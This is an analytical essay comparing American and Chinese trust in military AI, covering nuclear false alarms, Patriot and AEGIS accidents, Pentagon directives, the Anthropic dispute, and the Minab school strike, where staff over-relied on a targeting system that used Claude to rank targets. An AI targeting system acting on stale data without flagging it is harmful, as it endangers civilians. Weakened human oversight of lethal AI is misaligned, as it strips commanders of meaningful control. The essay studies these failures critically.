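Chinese researchers know about the problem of false alarms. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy published studies in 2019 and 2020 on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In 2021, a writer in *PLA Daily* used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, wrote in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers all put their nuclear forces on higher alert.

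Richter and Tom conclude that the PLA probably wants to reduce false alarms with better technology rather than with procedures that would slow its response. The evidence supports this view much better than the idea that China doesn't care about false alarms.

### Why a missed attack might cost China more

China may have a good reason to fear failing to detect a real attack, regardless of whether it trusts machines or distrusts its officers. Yuan describes Chinese analysts' fear that American AI will become good enough at surveillance to find China's land- and sea-based nuclear launchers. The United States could then destroy many of them with precise conventional or nuclear strikes, and use AI-assisted missile defenses against any missiles China fired back.

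If this is right, China could lose its ability to retaliate by failing to notice an attack. The United States has a much larger arsenal and less reason to worry about this. The two countries could therefore have different thresholds even if their machines and officers were identical.

Suppose acting on a false alarm does 100 units of harm. If a surprise attack would destroy most of a country's nuclear force, missing it might do 900 units, so acting does less expected harm than waiting once the probability of a real attack passes 0.1. If stronger silos and better-hidden launchers reduce the harm of a miss to 100, that threshold rises to 0.5. The 2018 Tsinghua report similarly argued, without numbers, that a country could offset some of the instability AI causes by building silos that can survive a first strike.

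Vulnerability is a plausible explanation for China's fear of missed attacks, but not a complete one. If it were, China should have become more patient as its arsenal grew. Instead, China has built the systems it needs to respond faster. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* says that the move toward launching on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI on early-warning data. Chinese planners may think American capabilities have improved even faster than their own forces, or the PLA may value speed for other reasons.

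Yuan's analysts also fear that leaders could act on a mistaken warning. China's nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share bases or command networks, so an American strike on conventional targets could look like an attack on the nuclear forces. A leader with only minutes to decide might feel he had to launch his missiles before they were destroyed.

CSET also describes a scenario in which a government discovers during a crisis that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. Even if the system still works perfectly, leaders who no longer know whether their critical forces are reliable might escalate deliberately if they think war is about to start anyway.

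Yuan reports that these dangers are one reason Chinese analysts want people to remain central to nuclear command, a principle that both countries' presidents endorsed in 2024. His findings suggest that Chinese experts worry about false alarms as well as missed attacks.

### Whether China accepts more accidents

Some Americans make the broader claim that China is more willing to use technology that might fail. The leading proponent of this view is Bill Drexel, a former fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, he and Hannah Kelley warned that China's hurry to develop AI could end in catastrophe, and that Beijing's haste had "invited disaster" before.

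They explained their reasoning to Joe Webster, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. It goes roughly like this:

1. China's leaders and companies are in a hurry, and nearly always let the promise of a technology outweigh its risks.
2. When something goes wrong, officials manage the crisis badly and punish people who raise the alarm.
3. Censors then stop the public from learning what happened. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia".
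4. The public therefore stays optimistic about technology and doesn't demand better safeguards.

Their examples include He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment on human embryos and the early handling of COVID-19. Kelley added the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the blood transfusions that spread HIV in the 1990s, when the authorities also harassed or detained people who spoke out. She said about four in five Chinese people were more optimistic than worried about AI, compared with about 35 percent of Americans.

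Drexel and Caleb Withers went further in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), writing of the "outsized likelihood" that an AI catastrophe would begin in China. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) acknowledges that the Chinese government regulates AI but calls the country's "deficient safety culture" probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk.

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a communications satellite veered off course near Xichang and exploded in a village. CISSM's *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* says that more than a hundred villagers were killed or injured, and that China at first admitted to only six deaths.

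These cases are good evidence that Chinese authorities hide disasters, but weaker evidence that they are willing to risk them. A government might cover up an accident because it finds accidents so damaging. All the cases are civilian or commercial, and Drexel and Kelley chose them because they went badly. To show that China takes more risks than the United States, one would also need to count the Chinese projects that went well and compare similar American ones.

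Americans have also accepted plenty of risk from automation. Kahn and colleagues discuss Tesla's Autopilot, which helps drive a car but needs the driver to pay attention. The first American to die in an Autopilot crash, in 2016, had been watching a movie. Regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, more than seven years after that first death, and changed their software. By April 2024 the regulators were investigating that update too.

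The Tesla case fits Drexel and Kelley's point about learning, though it doesn't suggest that Americans are especially cautious. The crashes were public, so regulators could study them and put pressure on the company. The PLA could learn from its accidents without telling the public, but only if officers report faults honestly to their superiors. The party's own warnings about "fabricated training results" suggest that they often don't.

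### What the PLA's reluctance to talk shows

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, revealed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022) that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI. Both times the PLA refused to put the subject on the agenda, although Chinese diplomats and newspapers were publicly calling for talks. Allen worried that a Chinese warning system might wrongly report an American surprise attack, and that China would start a war in the belief that it was retaliating.

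Allen suggests that China had little to gain from taking part, so the PLA may still care about safety. The Pentagon already published a lot about its own safeguards, and China got credit for proposing talks without having to reveal anything. The PLA might also have wanted to hide how good or bad its AI was.

Distrust may also have played a part. An article in Foreign Policy (2022) described Chinese suspicions that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI were a way of avoiding international limits on autonomous weapons. Americans were just as suspicious of China's proposed ban, which covered only weapons that killed indiscriminately and could not be recalled once activated.

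Allen admits that Washington knows very little about how thoroughly the PLA tests its AI. This secrecy is itself dangerous, as he argues, but outsiders can't tell from the refusals whether the testing is good or bad.

### The "75% safety level"

The most striking evidence of Chinese tolerance for accidents is an anecdote that a former senior American official told DefenseScoop anonymously in 2024 (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). The American recalled an earlier discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked what the loss would be: "One dead American?"

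The American who told the story said twice that the Chinese official may have been joking. The story is one person's memory of one remark, and we don't know which system the official had in mind or whether he meant a 25 percent chance of an accident per use or over the system's lifetime. If he meant per use, the chance of using the system ten times without an accident would be about 6 percent (0.75 to the tenth power), and it's hard to imagine any military wanting such a system near its own troops.

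The second half of the remark, though a joke, is more revealing. A military that ignores harm to foreigners will accept a high rate of accidents that hurt only them. But killing a foreigner can have serious consequences for the country that does it.

In an exercise at the same dialogues, an algorithm's mistake caused one country's weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. Participants soon realized that the pilot's government would never believe it was an accident, so a technological failure could start a fight that neither country wanted. The former official thought this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who saw that general principles were not enough. The two groups went on to develop guidelines for testing military AI, including standards for investigating an accident and for keeping a system out of service until its owners have fixed the fault.

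The lower the error rate a military will accept, the more testing a system needs. Testers who want to be 95 percent confident that a system works at least 75 percent of the time need eleven successes in a row, because a system that works only 75 percent of the time would manage that less than 5 percent of the time. For the same confidence that it works at least 99 percent of the time, they need 299 in a row. A military in a hurry will be tempted by the lower standard. The PLA's short procurement deadlines would make the higher standard difficult to meet, but many of the contracts with those deadlines seem to be for prototypes, which don't have to meet it yet.

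Many Chinese experts want stricter standards, including those in Bresnick's study who called for better testing. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, finds that AI safety has become a higher priority for Beijing but remains tied to geopolitical competition. In 2023, Drexel and Kelley were skeptical of such signs because they couldn't tell how much influence the people warning about AI had or how much of China's official concern was for show. Their objection is fair for speeches at the United Nations, but it applies less well to engineers writing in Chinese about how to suppress false alarms.

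### How fear of Chinese carelessness affects American caution

American experts also accept some risk of accidents to avoid falling behind. Allen quotes a 2022 article by Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin, who warned that the United States could be overtaken if it moved too slowly and could build systems that cause deadly accidents if it moved too fast. They took safety seriously but thought being overtaken was the larger risk.

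*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the supposed race with China has become an excuse for abandoning safety standards that the United States developed during the Cold War. It cites Drexel and Kelley's work as an example of how people justify this.

*Promethean Rivalry* calls for democracies to set standards for AI, but it also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China and put less emphasis on risks when it promotes American AI abroad. It argues that poorer countries dislike hearing about AI's dangers and may choose Chinese AI instead, along with what the report considers China's worse approach to safety. If this is right, talking less about risk could make the world safer, though it could also make American developers less careful. A belief that China is reckless can therefore lead Americans to take more risks themselves, even if the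 belief is false.

### The US Army and Navy trusted different things

Different parts of the same military can also make opposite assumptions. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used AEGIS, two systems that do much the same job.

The Army leaned toward trusting the machine. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide and because Patriot had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and did little to develop judgment, and operators learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question".

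These habits contributed to the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, in some of which an operator approved a shot at a misidentified track.

The operator was supposed to act as an independent second check. Suppose a machine mislabels 1 in 100 friendly aircraft as enemies, and an operator who judges each case separately would catch 90% of these errors. That would leave 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 in danger. If the operator instead approves everything the machine recommends, 1 in 100 would still be in danger. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who said that a semiautomatic system with badly trained operators is in effect fully automatic.

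The Navy tended to trust people more than machines. Several trained sailors help identify each radar track on an AEGIS ship, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might well be faulty, and told crews to have as many aircraft as possible check a suspicious contact.

In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that AEGIS had correctly shown as civilian and climbing. Intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The crew therefore had reason to expect an attack and to fear missing one.

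The crew's misreading of the display may have mattered more than a low threshold for firing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the crew initially saw a 50 percent chance that the aircraft was hostile, and that a climbing civilian track was ten times as likely to come from an airliner as from an attacker. Reading the display correctly would have reduced the chance to about 9 percent. If they thought they saw the opposite, and that was ten times as likely to come from an attacker, the chance would have risen to about 91 percent. Both side A and side B in the earlier example would have held their fire at 9 percent and fired at 91 percent. With these numbers, the misreading would have caused the disaster whichever error the crew feared more.

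A military that trusts people over machines isn't necessarily slower to shoot. The Navy distrusted its equipment, yet the same manual set a low threshold for treating a contact as an enemy. It said that if time was short and a contact didn't give the right electronic response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| What the service leaned toward | The machine's judgment | The crew's judgment |
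| Reason or warning in its guidance | Missiles leave little time to decide | Identification equipment may fail |
| What went wrong | Operators approved a wrong identification | The crew misread a correct one |
| Result | Three deaths in 2003 | Nearly 300 deaths in 1988 |

The death tolls don't show that the Army's approach was safer, because an airliner carries far more people than a fighter. Comparing the approaches would require knowing how often each system could have made such a mistake. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach can eliminate accidents.

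The U.S. Army and Navy treated similar machines very differently. The threats they prepared for, their past experience and their training explain this better than democracy or American culture, which can't account for the difference because both services serve the same elected government and recruit from the same population. The PLA's services may also differ from one another, so an analyst who studied only its Rocket Force, where speed matters most, could easily overestimate how much the rest of the PLA trusts machines.

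## What the two governments order, use in war and agree on

Both governments say that people will stay in control of military AI. The United States has detailed rules on this, and in 2026 it fought a war in which it used AI to help plan the strikes. China has made proposals at the United Nations but has revealed little about its own rules or weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also pass rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials, and the military must develop training and tactics for them. A summary by the Department of War, as the department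 now calls itself, adds that anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The American government told the United Nations in a paper quoted in a Congressional Research Service primer that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment doesn't mean manual control. It said people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a ten-kilometer square over the next hour might have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody chose the individual tanks.

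The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the revision came out. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defenses such as Patriot and AEGIS are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version. Some ambiguity can be defended. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a strike on a building can usually wait, so one fixed procedure would be too slow for the ship or too lax for the building. But ambiguity also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the military has broken the rule, and the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on how the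 review process applied to any particular weapon.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also has large exemptions. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or "systems that are not weapon systems". Decision support software usually falls under the last exemption, so Maven, which helps staff choose targets but doesn't fire at them, is mostly outside the best-known American rule on military AI.

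President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version on September 16, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement since.

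Congress could write a stricter rule into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority. But Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the bill in July to protest the Iran war, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* found that the bill had not advanced since.

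### An "AI-first" military

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy ordering the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. Military Times describes this as redesigning the military's work around what AI can now do. Hegseth also told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. He could hold this view and still think that AI is often unreliable.

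In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

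In 2015 Robert Work predicted that authoritarian regimes would be drawn to total automation because they distrust people. Here American officers are considering something similar, but because people may be too slow, which was Work's reason for automating missile defense.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be accurate about the present, since the doctrine is about the future, but only if the official didn't count the older Patriot and AEGIS systems as AI. Both can already fire by themselves unless someone stops them.

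At the end of September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. The command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A planning memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) schedules it to begin operating on October 1, 2027. Its mission is to supply large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive weapons with inexpensive ones. The memo also directs the services to create careers in robotics, so the plan requires more specialists as well as more machines.

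The Pentagon has had trouble following its own guidance on safety. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had at least begun to follow six principles the Pentagon set out in 2021, but four said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after the military started using it. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten positions.

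Ten projects are too small a sample to infer much about all 300. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. Still, the survey shows that written principles are poor evidence of what American developers do.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also called for contracts that let the military put AI to any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, after this refusal, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth labeled it a risk to the military's supply chain. By October, a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, C4ISRNET reported.

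Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and, according to NDTV, that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon's argument was instead about who sets the rules, so an official could agree with Amodei that Claude shouldn't fly an armed drone by itself and still think the government should make that decision.

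The dispute had practical consequences because Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Using them can be lawful with the right approvals, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's own.

Trump's June memorandum is meant to stop this from happening again. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a military AI system, degrade the system or secretly make material changes to it. They must also cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum presents these measures as protecting soldiers and "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command".

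The American account of China has a similar problem, because replacing officers with machines means trusting whoever builds the machines. The White House had found that a supplier outside the chain of command could refuse its demands, and it tried to remove that veto. A democracy can therefore also worry about the loyalty of the companies that supply its technology, though a company that states its limits in a contract is very different from a general who mutinies.

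The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders new methods for testing it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as combining faster adoption with some new restraints. It also repeats, without giving evidence, the American claim that rivals use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

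### The strike on Minab

The day after Trump's order against Anthropic, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports a toll of at least 168.

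American planners relied on Maven, a system from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as satellite images and radar. According to Military Times, Maven also classifies targets and recommends weapons, and it used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for the strikes. Trump's order evidently had not removed Claude from Maven before the war began.

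The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials involved in it told reporters that it was all but finished and had found a series of smaller failures instead of one disastrous decision. Their account, in the Los Angeles Times, goes roughly like this:

1. American intelligence recorded the site as part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been.
2. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. Satellite images from 2018 show bright paint and a soccer field.
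3. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting.
4. Before the war, the old record went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
5. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken hours in earlier wars.
6. None of the later reviewers caught the error, and nobody from the military's civilian protection teams looked at the site.

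Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 percent, and the one at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. The teams' reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have saved the school.

Nobody has shown that an algorithm chose to attack a school, as the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says humans kept the final decision on what to strike. Former military officials blamed people for giving Maven stale data. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and a spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies".

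The officials involved in the investigation blamed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What might have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence | The database still listed a military site | Regular checks of old records |
| A lost warning | An analyst logged changes in 2019 | A link between the two systems |
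| Over-reliance on Maven | Some staff expected it to catch stale data | Telling staff what it didn't check |
| Haste | More than 1,000 targets in a day | Fewer targets or more time |
| Staff cuts | No civilian protection review | A mandatory review |

These explanations are compatible, since the error had to get past each of these possible checks. The people choosing targets may never have seen the analyst's warning, so staff did not necessarily ignore it.

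Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in another strike in Iran. The mission said the failure to verify that the school was a military target "went beyond negligence". This finding concerns people's duty to the civilians in the building, and it would be just as serious if no AI had been involved.

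### What Minab shows about American trust in machines

Mistakes like this one happened before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The American government said that intelligence officers had used a poor method to locate a Yugoslav military agency, that their databases listed the embassy at its old address, and that later reviews missed the mistake. One intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. The Chinese government did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

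The Belgrade case makes it hard to blame Minab on AI alone. AI may have added a false sense that a person or a machine had already checked the target records.

- If the software catches nine of them, only one bad record remains, and a target without a warning has about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.
- If the software doesn't look for outdated records, all ten remain, and the chance is 1 percent.

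When the screen shows no warning, it looks the same to the staff whether or not the software is checking. If they wrongly think it is checking, they will underestimate the danger tenfold. The officials' account of Central Command describes an error of omission, which is a form of automation bias. It is also a good example of overtrust, because some staff relied on Maven for something its maker says it was never meant to do.

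Speed raised the risk of a terrible mistake, even if it didn't lower the quality of any single decision, because it let commanders strike more targets. If each target has a 0.1 percent chance of being a terrible mistake, a commander who strikes 10 targets has about a 1 percent chance of making at least one. With 1,000 targets, the chance is 63 percent.

A military can use the time that software saves to strike more targets or to check them better. If a civilian protection review takes half an hour, ten people working ten hours a day could review 1,000 targets in five days, while one person would need 50. Such reviews were still possible with the software, but Hegseth had cut the review staff, and commanders had decided not to involve those who were left.

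The evidence supports only the claim that some staff in one American headquarters trusted a system to do more than it did, in a rush that their political leaders had ordered. It is weak evidence of how the average American officer sees AI. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many of the other targets were wrong, how often staff rejected Maven's recommendations, or how many errors it helped them avoid. The account also comes from anonymous officials, and the finding that staff relied too much on the software is convenient for the people who set the pace.

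Minab gives Chinese officials a better example to support their charge that the United States lets AI affect war decisions too much. But it doesn't show that Americans gave an algorithm the power to determine life and death, because people drew up the database, ordered the rush and approved the strikes.

The remedy so far has been more AI. Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some already. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps, a check that would bore a person who had to do it a thousand times. Whether this makes another Minab less likely depends partly on whether staff still check targets themselves once software does it too.

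### The weapons China would ban

China told a United Nations meeting in April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In working papers for the same talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed the characteristics of the weapons it had in mind. The 2022 paper calls these weapons "unacceptable" and gives them five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal.
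- They operate without any human intervention or control throughout the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five to be banned. Hardly any real weapon does, and no sensible general would want one that did. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little. A government could sign it and go on building drones that find and attack tanks by themselves, as long as the drones could tell tanks from civilian vehicles.

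The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous but stay under human control. They must comply with the law of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. This standard is tougher, but some weapons fit neither category. For example, a drone that nobody can recall would not be "acceptable", even if it falls outside the "unacceptable" category because it attacks only military radars and doesn't learn.

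China has owned such a weapon for decades. In the 1990s it bought the Harpy drone from Israel. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar without a person approving the strike. Chinese firms later displayed a similar drone.

China's definition of the weapons to be banned is so narrow that it gets credit for supporting a ban that restricts the PLA very little. Its support is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders distrust autonomous weapons. A narrow ban may be easier to agree on, though, and the American government opposes any new treaty.

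China's December 2021 position paper on military AI is broader. It asks countries to show restraint, to avoid seeking absolute military advantage through AI and to hold people ultimately responsible. It also calls for training operators and for "necessary" human interaction with a weapon throughout its life. The word "necessary", like the American "appropriate", lets each military decide how much human involvement is enough.

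### What China has fielded

There is little public evidence about Chinese autonomous weapons other than the Harpy. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles, including four-legged robots known as wolves. A parade doesn't show whether a machine picks its own targets, whether it works when an enemy jams it, or whether a soldier steers it remotely.

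In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Pentagon gives much the same reason for its own programs.

China has not fought a large war since AI of this kind existed, so it has no wartime record to compare with the American one in Iran. Nobody can say whether a Chinese headquarters under the same pressure would have caught the error at Minab. The PLA's worries about false reporting suggest that its databases may also have outdated or invented entries. Its slower, more centralized decisions might give staff more time to notice them, or might only mean that more people approve the same mistake. The documented American failure therefore doesn't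 show that either country would do better than the other in war.

### Nuclear weapons and the summits

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House announced this, and China's summary of the meeting repeated it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese report. This is the two governments' firmest agreement on the subject because their accounts of it match.

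But the agreement covers only the decision. American policy went further in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to the information a president relies on. If software merged the data from China's satellites and radars into a single finding that an attack was under way, and Xi ordered a launch because of it, a human would still have made the decision. China could therefore start a nuclear war over a software fault without breaking the 2024 promise.

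The two countries have also attended a series of summits on responsible military AI, where governments can endorse a nonbinding text.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI at The Hague. More than 50 countries have since joined it, but China has not.

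Whether a government signs or refuses to sign is a poor guide to how much it trusts machines or what its military does with its weapons. The change of president explains the American refusal in 2026 more simply than a jump in trust since 2024, because the new administration disliked international limits on AI. China may have had similar reasons for refusing in 2024, or may have preferred the United Nations to meetings that American allies hosted.

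### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On November 19, 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from that interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
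- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Bessent didn't seem to notice how much these promises differ. The first would cover every interceptor a ship fires, and would rule out automatic missile defense if "involved" means more than switching the system on. The last would require only that a person give the order to start a war.

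The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. The foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to a Czech report from Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA found that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

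According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a reporter that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He added that "whoever wins SI wins".

The two accounts don't contradict each other. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but China preferred not to put it in writing, or Bessent may have reported a general remark about human control as a promise about military operations. In 2024 both governments published the same commitment, but this time only the American side described a military one, so it would be unwise to assume that Shenzhen extended the nuclear agreement to other weapons.

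### Whether "human control" means the same thing

The American directive refers to human judgment, the Chinese papers to human control, and Bessent to human involvement. Applying these terms to the same cases is one way to find out whether they differ in meaning.

| Case | American directive | China's 2022 paper | Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general approves a day of strikes, and staff accept the software's list of targets | Doesn't cover the software | Doesn't cover the software | Allowed |
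| A crew watches a missile defense system that fires by itself | Allowed | Acceptable, if the crew can stop it | Depends on what "involved" means |
| A drone that nobody can recall hunts for radars | Possible, with senior approval | In neither category | Probably allowed if a person launched it |
| A weapon that learns and kills indiscriminately, and that nobody can stop | Unlawful to use | Unacceptable | Forbidden for "major" actions |

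The two governments agree on the first and last rows. Both would permit the first, which is roughly what happened before Minab, and the last describes a weapon that neither is likely to want. On the rows in between, the Chinese paper puts more weight on being able to stop a weapon, and the American directive on the judgment of whoever sends it out. A weapon with a stop button and a careless operator would therefore be more acceptable under the Chinese standard, while the American standard would be more favorable to one that a careful officer sends out but can't recall.

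Trump's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The Tsinghua glossary's definition is similar, but adds that people must bear final responsibility. The White House puts accountability in a separate part of its policy. Commanders remain responsible under the American rules too, so the difference is more in how the documents are drafted than in what the two sides believe.

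A bigger difference may be which human has control. A single officer answers for an American operation, while a party committee settles major issues in a PLA unit. "Human control" could mean a captain who can cancel a strike or a leader in Beijing whose order nobody below can question. A machine that carried out Xi's orders without any officer's approval would be under human control. Such a machine is the danger described in the American account of China, and neither government's wording rules it out.

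### What either side could verify

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen agreement. Monitoring would be hard even with goodwill, because inspectors can count missile silos but can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight.

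Records of each decision would help a little, because they could show that an officer approved a strike and how long he looked at it first. If a thousand approvals took four seconds each, nobody could have checked much. But a slow approval doesn't prove that the officer thought about it. The AI researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times reports her concern that people often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Neither military would willingly show its records to the other, because they would reveal how it finds targets.

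Each country could take smaller steps, such as demonstrating that a particular weapon stops on command or sharing what it learned from an accident. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war are still lacking. The two countries could work through such scenarios together without revealing any software.

At the moment, China can check American promises better than the United States can check Chinese ones. Chinese officials can read the directive, the auditors' survey and the testimony to Congress, and American newspapers have reported how Central Command went wrong. The PLA publishes nothing like this. But the Pentagon has withheld the Minab investigation and its new targeting doctrine, so American openness depends heavily on leaks.

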